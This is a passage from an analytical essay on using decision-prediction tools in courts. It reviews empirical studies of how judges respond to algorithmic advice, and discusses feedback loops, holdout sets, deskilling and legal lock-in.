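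Copus worked out a version for the US federal appeals courts and called it "statistical precedent": a figure for how often the court has reversed cases like the one at hand. These courts' caseload grew by 1,436% between 1960 and 2010. The share of decisions that a larger group of the court's judges reheard fell from 1.5% in 1964 to 0.19%. Copus would use the figure to decide where judges should spend their limited attention:

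- When a panel's decision departs widely from it, the court would alert the other judges, who could comment or call for a rehearing.
- When the figure is near 50%, the panel would normally publish its opinion as binding precedent, because the existing law evidently doesn't settle the matter.
- Staff attorneys would handle the appeals with a very predictable outcome, instead of nearly all appeals by people without lawyers.
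- A public list would show how many unpublished decisions with a high degree of error each judge had joined.

Copus treats cases with predictions near 50% as the ones most worth a judge's time, whereas Ash's program offers no guidance on them. In the Ninth Circuit data, panels did publish opinions more often when the model predicted a closer split, and later courts cited those opinions more. Copus suggests a separate cut-off for people without lawyers, whose past appeals may have received too little attention, so that the records of those appeals don't put them at a disadvantage again.

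The public list is the most contentious proposal. Copus printed one for 2010 and 2011 that named judges and gave counts ranging from 1 to 14. The counts aren't adjusted for how many cases each judge heard, and semi-retired and visiting judges may hear far fewer. Roger Michalski, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2020, admired the idea of guiding judges' attention rather than their decisions, but thought naming judges could make courts less willing to adopt it. Michalski also wanted more detail about the data and the model.

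### Whether review avoids the objections to advice

Laqueur and Copus argue that using predictions to review decisions already made largely avoids the usual objections to algorithms in court. Two of their reasons apply equally to a robot clerk, because they are advantages of predicting decisions, however the court uses the predictions. Courts record how they decided every case, so the model avoids the gaps in risk assessment data, and every court has past decisions to train a model on.

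Laqueur and Copus make a better argument about fair procedure. Courts already screen appeals through fees and brief staff reviews, so having a program do the screening takes little away from anyone. But extra attention for some cases may leave less for others. They also suggest that courts could charge higher fees as the degree of error falls, so that confident litigants could pay to challenge the program's assessment. A claimant whose case depended on a fact missing from the database would then pay more for a judge to look at it.

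They would publish the model, arguing that a litigant who games it gains only a second look at a weak case. This holds for litigants who lost, but one who won a weak case has a reason to make it look ordinary and avoid the second look. Copus expects such gaming to be rare, since it would be difficult and unpredictable, but concedes that nobody can be sure in advance. The suggested defences are to use only facts that are hard to manipulate, or to average several different models.

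Laqueur and Copus point out that people still make every decision under review, so the model can follow judges as their views change. But review does worst when judges share a bias. In the earlier example of 100 identical benefit appeals that should all succeed, a shared bias gives each judge an 80% chance of refusing. The 80 wrongful refusals each have a degree of error of 0.2, so the program selects none of them. It instead selects the 20 correct decisions, which each have a degree of error of 0.8. If the reviewing judges have the same bias, they will overturn about 16 of these, and only four people will win. That is slightly better than if every judge had followed a robot clerk, when nobody would win, but much worse than having no program, when about 20 would. More careful judges, or judges from another court, might uphold all 20 correct decisions, but they would never see the 80 wrongful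 refusals.

The prediction can also influence the first judge even if she never sees it. Copus hopes that panels will try harder to follow the court's collective view if they know that colleagues will hear about outliers. A judge who knows this has a reason to guess what the program would predict, which makes it harder to claim that judges' views will evolve without the program's guidance.

The prediction can influence the reviewing judge more directly. If she knows that a decision has a degree of error of 0.95, she also knows what the program predicted and has in effect received its advice. Copus thinks it unlikely that the figure would sway judges but wants courts to watch for it. A court could hide the figure and mix the selected decisions with ordinary ones chosen at random, so that the judge could infer less from being sent a case. Copus already recommends close review of a small random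 sample to catch a malfunctioning program.

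## How judges respond to algorithmic advice

Most of the evidence from real courts concerns risk assessments, which predict what a defendant will do rather than what a typical judge would decide, so it only partly applies to a robot clerk. With either tool, a judge gets an official prediction about the case and is free to ignore it. Studies of risk assessments can therefore show how often such advice changes judges' decisions and whether judges can tell good advice from bad.

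Studies of risk scores are a poorer guide to how persuasive a robot clerk, which predicts what a typical judge would decide, would be. A judge can believe a risk score and still decide against the recommendation because she thinks the risk is worth taking. A robot clerk's prediction already reflects how much risk her colleagues accept, so she would need some other reason to depart from it, such as an unusual fact or a belief that her colleagues are wrong. That might make her follow it more often. But she probably already has some idea of how her colleagues decide, so the prediction may give her less new information than a risk score would.

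### How far advice moves decisions

The best evidence comes from Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomised trial there of how risk scores affect judges' decisions in a real criminal court. To the researchers' knowledge, it was the first such trial anywhere.

Shortly after an arrest in Dane County, a judicial officer decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, or to require cash bail. The tool in the trial, the Public Safety Assessment, uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6. It also flags a raised risk of violent crime. A second formula turns the scores and the flag into a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail.

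From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff gave the judge a printout of the scores and the recommendation only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, so prosecutors couldn't steer a case into either group. In both groups, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's job, family or record.

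In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 cases from the first year. Staff calculated the recommendation in every case, so the researchers could compare it with the judge's decision even when she hadn't seen it.

| Recommendation | Judge's decision | Share of cases, judge not shown the recommendation | Share of cases, judge shown it |
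|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge agreed with the recommendation 75.5% of the time when she saw it and 69.9% of the time when she didn't, so seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. A court with a robot clerk could mistake agreement for influence even more easily, because the program is built to predict what judges would do anyway. If its confidence is 90%, judges will agree with it about 90% of the time even if they never look at it.

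A better measure is the share of disagreements that the advice removed. The judge disagreed with the tool in 30.1% of cases when she hadn't seen its recommendation, and seeing it lowered that rate by 5.6 percentage points. If the advice never led her to disagree when she would otherwise have agreed, it changed her decision in about 19% of the cases where she would have disagreed. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 30%.

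The earlier example of 1,000 cases assumed that judges adopt half of the predictions they see, which cut the expected disagreements between two judges from 211 to 148. If they adopt only 19%, the number falls to about 189. So if judges treated a robot clerk like the Dane County tool, it would remove only about a tenth of the disagreement. These figures don't measure whether the new decisions are better.

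The judge required cash bail in about 25% of cases in both groups. The advice changed which defendants had to pay but left the number nearly the same, so a study that only counted bail orders would have missed the effect.

The full trial had similar results. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, found that decisions moved modestly toward the recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 for the risk of a new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the judge had the printout, compared with 58% when she didn't. But the tool had no detectable effect on new crime, missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended or the measures of racial fairness. For example, 28% of people in the printout group committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group.

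Griffin and colleagues suggest that the scores had no effect on crime because they didn't separate risky people from safe ones very well in Dane County, and because bail seemed to deter hardly anyone. They estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would misbehave after a signature bond but not after a small cash bail. The second reason wouldn't apply to a benefit tribunal, where a changed decision immediately changes whether someone gets the money. The shift in decisions is therefore more informative about a robot clerk than the lack of any effect on crime.

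Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the wider research on risk assessments in criminal courts and concluded that these tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. An earlier review they cite pooled 22 studies and found that the tools were associated with 37% lower odds of incarceration, which is more than a modest effect. But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, so the randomised trial deserves more weight.

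Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also see no sign that judges rely too heavily on these tools. That is reassuring about the tools courts have used so far, most of which are simple checklists with limited accuracy. The pretrial tools in one review they cite had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.73. A judge who gives little weight to a mediocre risk score might rely much more on an accurate prediction of what her colleagues would do.

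### Whether the decisions get better

Randomisation partly solves the problem that Kleinberg and colleagues faced in New York, which is that nobody can observe what a jailed person would have done if released. Suppose each half of a trial includes 500 people who would behave well if released on a signature bond. If judges release 400 of them in one half and 380 in the other, the court will have records of both numbers, because it tracks how released people behave. Judges in the second half must therefore have required bail from 20 more people who would have behaved well, although nobody can identify them. This lets researchers calculate the difference between the two halves' error rates without knowing either rate.

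With this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference between the judge's error rates with and without the tool's recommendation. In some cases her decisions moved closer to the tool's recommendations, but this didn't make them noticeably more accurate. She also didn't seem to get better at choosing which recommendations to reject.

The researchers then compared the judge with the tool deciding alone. The tool never decided alone in the trial, so they could only calculate the best and worst results it might have had. It would have required cash bail in about 36% of cases, compared with the judge's 25%, and much of the extra bail would have fallen on people who would have behaved well without it. The judge alone did better on violent crime if requiring unnecessary bail is at least about a third as bad as failing to require necessary bail. For the judge to do better on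 missed court dates, unnecessary bail had to be about 1.6 times as bad. Llama 3, an older language model given the same facts as the tool, was also harsher than the judge and less accurate.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also used the data to work out when to show the advice. The best rule they found would show it only when the scores for missing court and for a new crime were both fairly high and the violence flag was on. This resembles Ash's idea of advising only in clear cases, except that judges would get no advice about people who were clearly safe. Compared with never showing the advice, the rule would have prevented only about one error in every 100 cases.

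These figures come from about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them partly to illustrate their method. Imai and colleagues, working with the same early data, saw hints that the tool made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men. A court should probably wait for stronger evidence of this, but opposite effects on different groups can produce an average effect near zero.

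### Which judges gain by overriding

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges saw a report with risk scores, a recommendation and some facts that the algorithm didn't use. They generally decided from the report before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes.

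The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. They rejected 12% of those to release someone and 54% of those to detain. The advice still seemed to affect their decisions, because the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detention.

A judge may override an algorithm because she wants to release more people, or because she disagrees about who is risky. To separate the two, Angelova and colleagues asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as the judge, starting with those it rated safest. They used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to estimate how the people she detained would have behaved. Some judges release almost everyone below a given risk score, and the researchers used the pattern across judges to estimate how much misconduct there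 would be if a judge released them all.

On average, the judges' choices led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have at the same release rate, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random. The version in the *Review of Economic Studies* reports the same 90/10 split.

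The algorithm looked worse than the judge in Dane County, but the two results may be compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Ben-Michael and colleagues included the effect of the tool's harsh cut-off, while Angelova and colleagues removed that effect by holding the release rate fixed. An algorithm could rank defendants well and still do worse than the judge in the first comparison because its cut-off was too strict. The mid-Atlantic city had also developed and tested its tool on its own defendants, so that tool may have ranked them better.

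The successful judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar in the data. The two groups had similar experience and politics, though the successful judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The main difference was apparently how the two groups used facts the algorithm didn't have. The less successful judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to warning signs in the report, which predicted more. They also detained more low-risk defendants after a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

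In a survey, the weaker judges gave more weight than the stronger ones to demographic factors such as race, and less to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

Angelova and colleagues also built models that predicted the judges' own decisions from the facts available to the algorithm. The weaker judges did worse than the models of their decisions, as one would expect from Kleinberg and colleagues' "predicted judge", but the stronger judges did better than theirs. A court that used the robot clerk to push every judge toward the typical decision would therefore probably improve most judges' bail decisions and worsen those of the best few.

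It would be hard to exempt the few judges who are best at overriding. Even with nearly 38,000 cases and a record of what defendants later did, the estimates were too imprecise to identify which individual judges were good at it. A court deciding contract or benefit cases would have no such record. It could count how often each judge departs from the prediction, but in this study the good and bad overriders departed about equally often.

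### Departures that most judges share

Judges also override advice for reasons that have little to do with prediction. In 2003 Virginia introduced a risk assessment for sentencing, mainly so that judges would send fewer low-risk offenders to prison. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a 2024 study by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that an offender's age, marital status, employment and race all helped predict whether the judge would depart from the tool's advice. Departures linked to age, marital status and employment tended to be lenient, but Black offenders tended to get longer sentences.

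Stevenson and Doleac's tentative simulation suggests that if judges had always followed the advice, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, with slightly more reoffending. The tool could have done roughly what the legislature wanted, but judges' departures from its advice prevented this.

A robot clerk predicts what a typical judge would decide, so a departure that most judges make becomes part of its prediction. The model could learn the longer sentences for Black offenders, as Ash warned, even without race as an input if other facts in the database are related to race. Researchers would then no longer see the kind of overrides that revealed the racial gap in Virginia, and a low override rate would not be evidence that the gap had closed.

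The influence of the Virginia tool also declined over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think this should somewhat reassure people who fear that judges will come to depend on algorithms. It may, but judges could lose interest in a tool because it is inaccurate, because the novelty wears off, or because nobody reminds them to use it. Each reason would have different implications for a better tool. Because influence can decline, a court's short pilot of a robot clerk could overstate its effect on consistency and the time it saves.

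### Cover for a decision that goes wrong

The studies so far treat advice as a source of information, but Albright (2025) shows in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that a recommendation can change decisions even when it gives the judge no new information about the case.

In Kentucky, judges set bail by phone after a court employee described the case. From March 2011 the employee could also tell the judge whether a new checklist rated the defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a state law added a recommendation to set no money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. The method for calculating risk stayed the same. About 90% of defendants fell into those two categories. Judges had previously released only 32% of defendants without money bail, so the legislature was asking for much more leniency. A judge who disagreed with the recommendation only had to say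 a few words, such as "flight risk".

Albright studied about 131,000 bail decisions from 2011 to 2013. After the law took effect, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by about half relative to the trend for high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation.

Part of that rise could have come from the risk levels, because the law also required judges to consider them, and some hadn't done so before. To estimate how often judges had already used the levels, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the risk level changes but the recommendation doesn't. The jump in decisions there suggested that judges had already used them in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the other 20%, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased release without money bail by 30% to 40% for defendants near the line between moderate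 and high risk. Release without money bail also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with minor charges and no risk factors, whom any judge could already see were low-risk.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation to release lets judges share the blame if the defendant commits misconduct. Suppose, with invented figures, that money bail gives a defendant a 50% chance of staying in jail, and release without bail carries a 20% chance of misconduct. The judge counts jailing someone as a harm of 1 and public blame for misconduct as a harm of 4. The expected harm is 0.5 if she sets bail and 0.8 if she releases the defendant, so she sets bail. If a recommendation to release halves the blame, the expected harm of release falls to 0.4, and she releases the defendant, although her estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

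The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Judges may instead have felt they should do what the legislature asked, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) offer some support for the blame theory in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*. They found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote, and went back to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so following the recommendations more often didn't seem to make the judges' decisions more accurate.

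A robot clerk could protect a judge from criticism even better, because she could say that most of her colleagues would have done the same. Departing from the prediction would also be riskier for her if anyone could find out what it was. Under Ash's rule, she would lose this protection in close cases, where she might need it most. If one outcome is more likely to get her criticised, withholding the prediction could push her toward the other. Nobody has shown that this happens, but the possibility is a reason to check how judges decide uncertain cases after a court installs the tool.

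The Kentucky evidence is also some reason for a court to show a probability instead of a label such as "refuse". Judges there already had the risk levels, but adding an explicit recommendation changed their decisions. A robot clerk's probability also suggests an outcome, but the judge still chooses how much risk of being in the minority to accept.

### Advice about the decision itself

Sentencing guidelines are closer to a robot clerk than risk scores are, because they suggest a decision to the judge. Albright cites a 2012 study by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl of cases where the guideline sentence was miscalculated. When an error made the recommended sentence too high or too low, the judge's sentence tended to move in the same direction. The errors had nothing to do with the crime or the offender, so this is good evidence that judges in real cases anchor on the recommendation.

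It also suggests that judges don't reliably notice when the suggested figure is wrong. A robot clerk would have a similar problem if an official entered a fact incorrectly. Even with the correct fact in the file, the judge might stay too close to a prediction based on the wrong one.

A robot clerk might influence judges less than guidelines do, because its predictions would lack the guidelines' legal authority. Imai and colleagues mention two earlier experiments on bail guidelines, the Manhattan Bail Project of the 1960s and the Philadelphia Bail Experiment of the 1980s. These are useful precedents for testing how judges respond to being given a standard for a decision, but a judge can't learn from a guideline how likely her colleagues are to follow it in the case at hand.

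*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* tested advice about the decision itself on ordinary people, who considered testimonies in a legal case and gave a judgment either before or after seeing an AI's assessment. When the assessment was wrong, people who saw it before judging were less accurate than people who judged first. When it was right, seeing it beforehand seemed to help in the first experiment, but the benefit wasn't statistically significant in the second, which had a larger and more varied sample.

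That supports having the judge decide before she sees the prediction, but perhaps only weakly. A judge has more training than the participants and has to give reasons, which may make her less likely to follow an obviously bad assessment. But she also has more cases to get through, which may make her more likely to follow it.

### A drafting assistant in Pakistan

The trial that Ash ran in Pakistan with Sultan Mehmood and Christoph Goessmann was much larger, but it tested JudgeGPT, a chatbot that judges use for research, summaries and drafting. When a judge asks a question, JudgeGPT searches about 129,000 judgments and statutes, adds the ten most relevant passages to the question and uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models to answer with citations. It does not estimate what a typical judge would decide, so the trial tests AI assistance in general and can't show whether a robot clerk works.

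The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 judges, about half of the country's trial judges, to three groups. Only about a quarter were familiar with language models before the experiment.

| Access to JudgeGPT | Training | Judges | Average logins | Average prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Six lectures on using the tool | 1,197 | About 56 | About 212 |
| Yes | General course on technology and law | 180 | About 10 | About 25 |
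| No | General course on technology and law | 182 | None | None |

Judges trained to use the tool sent about eight times as many prompts as those who only got access to it. They made more requests to improve or summarise a text and asked fewer open-ended legal questions, which the course had warned were more likely to produce invented answers. They used the tool less after the first weeks but hadn't stopped by week 40.

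The researchers estimate that courts resolved 6.3% more cases at the median level of exposure, or about 1,848 more a year in each district. Appeals fell by less than 1% of the usual rate. Judges with the tool didn't report working longer hours.

The 6.3% increase in resolved cases is less certain than the figures on use, because Pakistan's records count resolved cases by district, not by judge. The researchers compared districts where different shares of judges had received the tool and training in March 2024, using only one year of later results. In the median district, the share was about 20%. If only those judges worked faster, each would have had to resolve about 30% more cases to produce the increase. That is a large gain from a tool they opened about three times every two weeks. It is possible, since a single good draft might save hours, but the true effect may well be smaller.

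The evidence on quality is encouraging but limited. The fall in appeals is too small and uncertain to provide much evidence, and it will take years to learn how many of the decisions higher courts reverse. The researchers also had a GPT model compare judgments that the same judge had written before and after the course. The model chose the later judgment about 59% of the time for judges with the tool and training, and 42% of the time for those without the tool. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choices about 71% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other. However, the judgments from judges with the tool and training contained more AI-written text, and a GPT model may favor that style for reasons largely unrelated to legal quality.

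The trial suggests that a court shouldn't expect much from a robot clerk without teaching judges how to use it. They would need to learn which facts went into the prediction and what a confidence of 80% means, whereas JudgeGPT users need to learn to check citations.

In the chat logs, judges asked for information about law or procedure in nearly 60% of the prompts. In about a fifth, they delegated more substantive work, such as assessing the right decision or writing the reasons without much input from them. Those prompts are the closest to requests for a robot clerk's advice, but the answers came from a language model. Posner and Saran's experiments suggest that such models can decide quite differently from judges, so a judge who followed one might have decided less like her colleagues.

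## How use of the tool changes later decisions and data

Developers first train a decision predictor on decisions that judges made without it. Once a court starts using the predictor, some judges follow its predictions, and the developer trains the next model on the court's records of those decisions. The next model then looks more accurate, partly because the previous one influenced the decisions used to test it.

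Suppose 70% of a court's judges would grant a certain request, and the program, with a threshold of 0.65, shows a 70% chance of a grant. If half of the judges who would have refused follow the prediction, 85% now grant the request, and retraining raises the prediction to 85%. In general, if a share u of judges would reach the predicted outcome alone and a share w of the rest adopt it, the share on record becomes

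u + w(1 − u)

The program's error rate falls from 30% to 15%, although nobody has improved the program. A court that tolerates 20% errors would have rejected it before adoption but would approve it now.

If the judges' own views stay the same, half of the same 30% give way again the next year and the figure stays at 85%. It rises further only if some judges who resisted a prediction of 70% give way to one of 85%, or if some come to hold the predicted view themselves.

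In Bex and Prakken's limiting case, every judge follows the tool, so w is 1 and the tool's accuracy reaches 100% however bad it was at first. If w is 19%, as the Dane County trial suggests, the grant rate would rise only from 70% to about 76%, so the loop may be weak at first. But *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of such loops, warns that the effects may appear only after a model has been in use for some time.

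The loop probably does most harm when the first prediction is wrong. Suppose judges are really split 50–50 on a rare kind of request, but 14 of the 20 past cases happened to end in a grant. The program shows 70%, and half of the judges who would have refused decide to grant instead. Now 75% of the new cases end in a grant, which seems to confirm the 70% figure even though it came from chance.

### Feedback measured in other systems

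No study seems to have followed a court through this loop, but psychologists have measured part of it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set looked more sad or more happy. Half the sets were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. A program trained on their answers classified 65% of the sets as sad. New participants then judged each set before seeing the program's answer. Their initial answers were "sad" 49.9% of the time before they started using the program, 56.3% on average while they used it, and 61.4% in the last block of trials.

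The program exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with a 3-point tilt toward "sad", it reproduced the 3 points. When they trained it on random answers with the same tilt, it labelled every face "sad", which is the best guess if the faces don't help predict the answer. A robot clerk that showed only a label would exaggerate in the same way. If 80% of judges would refuse, it would show "refuse" every time. Showing the probability avoids this. Judging faces in half a second is also very different from deciding an appeal with a file and a hearing.

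Feedback can also improve decisions. Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, asked people to pack a knapsack with the most valuable items it could carry, with suggestions from models of varying quality. People working alone reached about 91% of the best possible value. They reached 89% with help from a model that reached 72% by itself, and just under 93% with help from one that reached 92%. A model retrained on people's answers should therefore improve from 72% to about 92% and stay there, though this is an extrapolation, because the researchers didn't retrain a model in rounds.

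People could see the value of both their own knapsack and the suggested one, yet they sometimes submitted the worse of the two. A judge has no such values to compare. Sühr and colleagues show that without them, whoever runs the system can't tell steady improvement from steady decline, because the model and the people end up agreeing in both cases.

In medicine, by contrast, acting on a prediction tends to make it look wrong in later data. A score warns that a pregnant woman has a high risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure, so her doctor prescribes aspirin and she stays well. A model retrained on records like hers then rates similar women as low-risk. Policing has a loop closer to a court's. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) describes how police find crime in the neighbourhoods where a program sends them, and those finds then train the program. But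 courts record a decision in every case they hear, so a court's prediction tool can distort outcomes without hiding whole groups of cases.

### What the threshold leaves in the records

With a threshold of 0.75, judges decide without a prediction only in the 30 benefit appeals in the uncertain band. After a few years, the tribunal has plenty of recent unaided decisions in close cases but none in clear ones, so it can't tell from its records what judges would now decide alone in the cases where the program advises them.

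None of the obvious ways to retrain the model solves this problem. A model trained only on new unaided decisions would have no clear cases to learn from. One trained on all new decisions would learn partly from the previous model's advice, and one trained only on decisions made before the tool was adopted would slowly go out of date.

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) points out that no loop of this kind arises if the data used for retraining don't depend on the decision. A tool that learns to predict judges' decisions can't meet that condition while judges see its advice, because those decisions are its training data.

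### Withholding predictions at random

The remedy is to withhold the prediction in a random share of cases, say one in ten, and to retrain the model on those cases. Medical statisticians call these cases a holdout set. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) compares using a holdout set to running a clinical trial, since it also shows what effect the predictions have.

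*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) compares retraining a model on a holdout set, a group of patients whose doctors did not see the score, with never updating the model and with retraining it on patients whose doctors did see the score. The paper proves that, under some simplifying assumptions, the holdout set does better in the long run, because it harms only the people held out, while the alternatives make the score worse for everyone. For a population of N people, the total harm from using a holdout set grows no faster than N^(2/3). With eight times as many people, the total harm would be at most about four times as high, or half as much per person, so a large court could withhold the prediction in a smaller share of cases than a small court.

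Holdout sets are ethically awkward in medicine because patients in them go without a score that might have helped them. But a court should find a holdout set easier to defend, at least until someone shows that the tool improves decisions.

A tribunal that hears 5,000 appeals a year and withholds one prediction in ten gets 500 clean decisions a year. Copus trained the Ninth Circuit model on 16,357 decisions, which would take more than 30 years to collect at that rate. So a tribunal of this size would probably use its clean decisions to correct the probabilities of its existing model and to retest the threshold. If 30% of appeals are above the threshold, about 150 of the 500 clean decisions would be too, enough for the kind of test described earlier.

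The judge also needs to know that the prediction is missing because of a random draw, or she may take its absence to mean that the case is close. The draw should include cases in the uncertain band too, because a judge who knows that the program found a case close doesn't decide it quite as she would have without the program.

A court also cannot treat overrides as if they were unaided decisions. In the first example, only the 15% of judges who still refused overrode the program, so a model trained on those overrides would always predict a refusal.

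Courts can withhold predictions at random, as Dane County did by giving the judge a printout only in even-numbered cases. But Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, doubt that the two sets of cases were independent. A judge who wants to be consistent may apply patterns she learned from the scores to cases without a score. She may also pay less attention to a tool she sees only half the time than to one she sees every day, so a trial could understate the tool's eventual influence.

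There is decent evidence that people carry such patterns over. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), people who did a simulated diagnostic task with a biased AI kept making its errors after they stopped using it. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), telling people that the AI was wrong 20% of the time protected them better than telling them that it was right 80% of the time. General warnings also reduced the effect, but people who had used the AI still made more errors than people who never had.

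A case from a Toronto children's hospital is closer to professional work. SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care* describes a nurse practitioner who oversaw a model that predicted how serious a kidney condition was. The model was in a silent trial, so its output was not supposed to affect care, but she learned to anticipate its predictions. Over three years, the share of children she sent for an invasive scan fell from 80% to 58%. The hospital attributes the fall to the model and considers the lower rate an improvement. The case involves only one clinician and no comparison group, so the fall could have other explanations.

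Cases randomly chosen to be decided without a prediction show how judges who have used the tool decide without it, which may differ from how they would have decided if they had never seen it. A court could measure the difference by also varying exposure between judges, so that some see every prediction, some see half and a few see none. Few courts have enough judges to measure it precisely.

### New law and new kinds of case

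New statutes and precedents will change decisions whether or not a court uses the tool. The random share of cases held out from the tool helps to separate these changes from the tool's effect. If refusals rise by ten percentage points in both the held-out cases and the others, the law or the caseload has probably changed. If they rise only where judges see predictions, the tool is more likely to be the cause.

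The random share of appeals decided without predictions is less useful for sudden changes. If a new regulation affects 2% of the tribunal's 5,000 appeals, the random share will contain about ten of them in the first year. Switching off predictions for every affected appeal would produce about 100 unaided decisions.

Lawyers will adapt too. People can game the facts that go into a model, and they can also change which cases reach it. Laqueur and Copus give the example of a prisoner who would have put off his parole hearing because he rightly expected to lose. He learns that a risk assessment rates people like him as safe, so he goes ahead with the hearing. The model's prediction then misleads the commissioners because the model was trained on prisoners with better cases.

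The same could happen with a robot clerk if lawyers can see its predictions or work them out. Suppose 100 appeals look alike in the database and 80 of them would succeed. Lawyers notice and bring 50 weaker appeals that look the same on paper, of which only 10 would succeed before an unaided judge. The true rate is now 60% (90 of 150), but the program still shows 80%. Judges who follow it will allow some of the weak appeals, and the records will then make the 80% look more accurate than it is. The random share would reveal the true rate, but correcting the prediction would put all 150 appeals in the uncertain band, so the original claimants would lose a favourable prediction because of other people's filings.

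People may also drop good cases that look bad on paper. Those cases never reach a judge, with or without a prediction, so the random share can't correct for their absence.

### Losing practice

Bex and Prakken worry that judges who have to consult a predictor will feel pressure to accept its answer and become intellectually "lazy". Judges who think less hard about routine cases for long enough may also get worse at deciding them alone.

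The best evidence on whether using AI erodes skill is mixed. It comes from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible growths on a screen. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a study in which doctors' unaided detection rate for one type of growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had routinely used AI. That study only compared results before and after, so something else may have caused the drop. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after their use of AI. Less experienced doctors found more growths while using it. After they stopped, neither they nor the experienced doctors were significantly better or worse than at the start, although with so few doctors a moderate change in either direction is still possible.

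A judge who must give reasons for each decision gets some practice even when she follows the prediction. Ash's rule also leaves the close cases to her, so she still gets practice in those. New judges seem more at risk of missing practice they need, since they may learn from routine cases what an ordinary claim looks like, which they must know to recognise an unusual one. Withholding predictions at random would give them some practice with routine cases.

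### Technological–legal lock-in

The broadest worry about feedback is that building programs trained on old decisions into courts will make the law harder to change. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argues this in *Cyborg Justice* (2019) and calls it "technological–legal lock-in". Common law changes through many mostly minor decisions by judges who absorb new social norms and eventually retire, but a program doesn't change unless somebody retrains it. Suggested remedies include compulsory updates, planned obsolescence and a dedicated budget for both.

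Updates won't be enough if the new data come from judges who saw the predictions. Suppose 80% of a tribunal's judges would refuse a certain kind of appeal on their own, and half of the others follow the prediction, so 90% refuse. Opinion then shifts, and only 60% would refuse on their own. With a threshold of 0.75, a program trained on unaided decisions would now leave the judge to decide alone. But 80% of the decisions in the tribunal's records are refusals (the 60% plus half of the remaining 40%), so the retrained program keeps predicting refusal.

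How far opinion has to shift before the prediction disappears depends on how often judges adopt it:

| Share of disagreeing judges who adopt the prediction | Prediction disappears when unaided support falls below |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| 19% | 69% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | Never |

In the last row, the program would keep predicting refusal even if every judge would allow the appeal when deciding alone. That is unlikely, since judges who feel strongly that the old view is wrong would presumably override the prediction more often. With the amount of influence measured in Dane County, lock-in would be slight.

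Crootof doubts that human judges will correct the problem. Courts expect judges to override a program in exceptional cases, but when social norms change, the program's decisions in ordinary cases come to seem unfair. A judge may also come to see the program's way of sorting cases as natural.

Laqueur and Copus reply that a model can follow judges as their views change, but this is true only if the model learns from recent decisions that no algorithm guided. Reviewing decisions after judges make them largely meets that condition. If a robot clerk advises judges before they decide, only the close cases and the random share, where it gives no advice, still provide such decisions.

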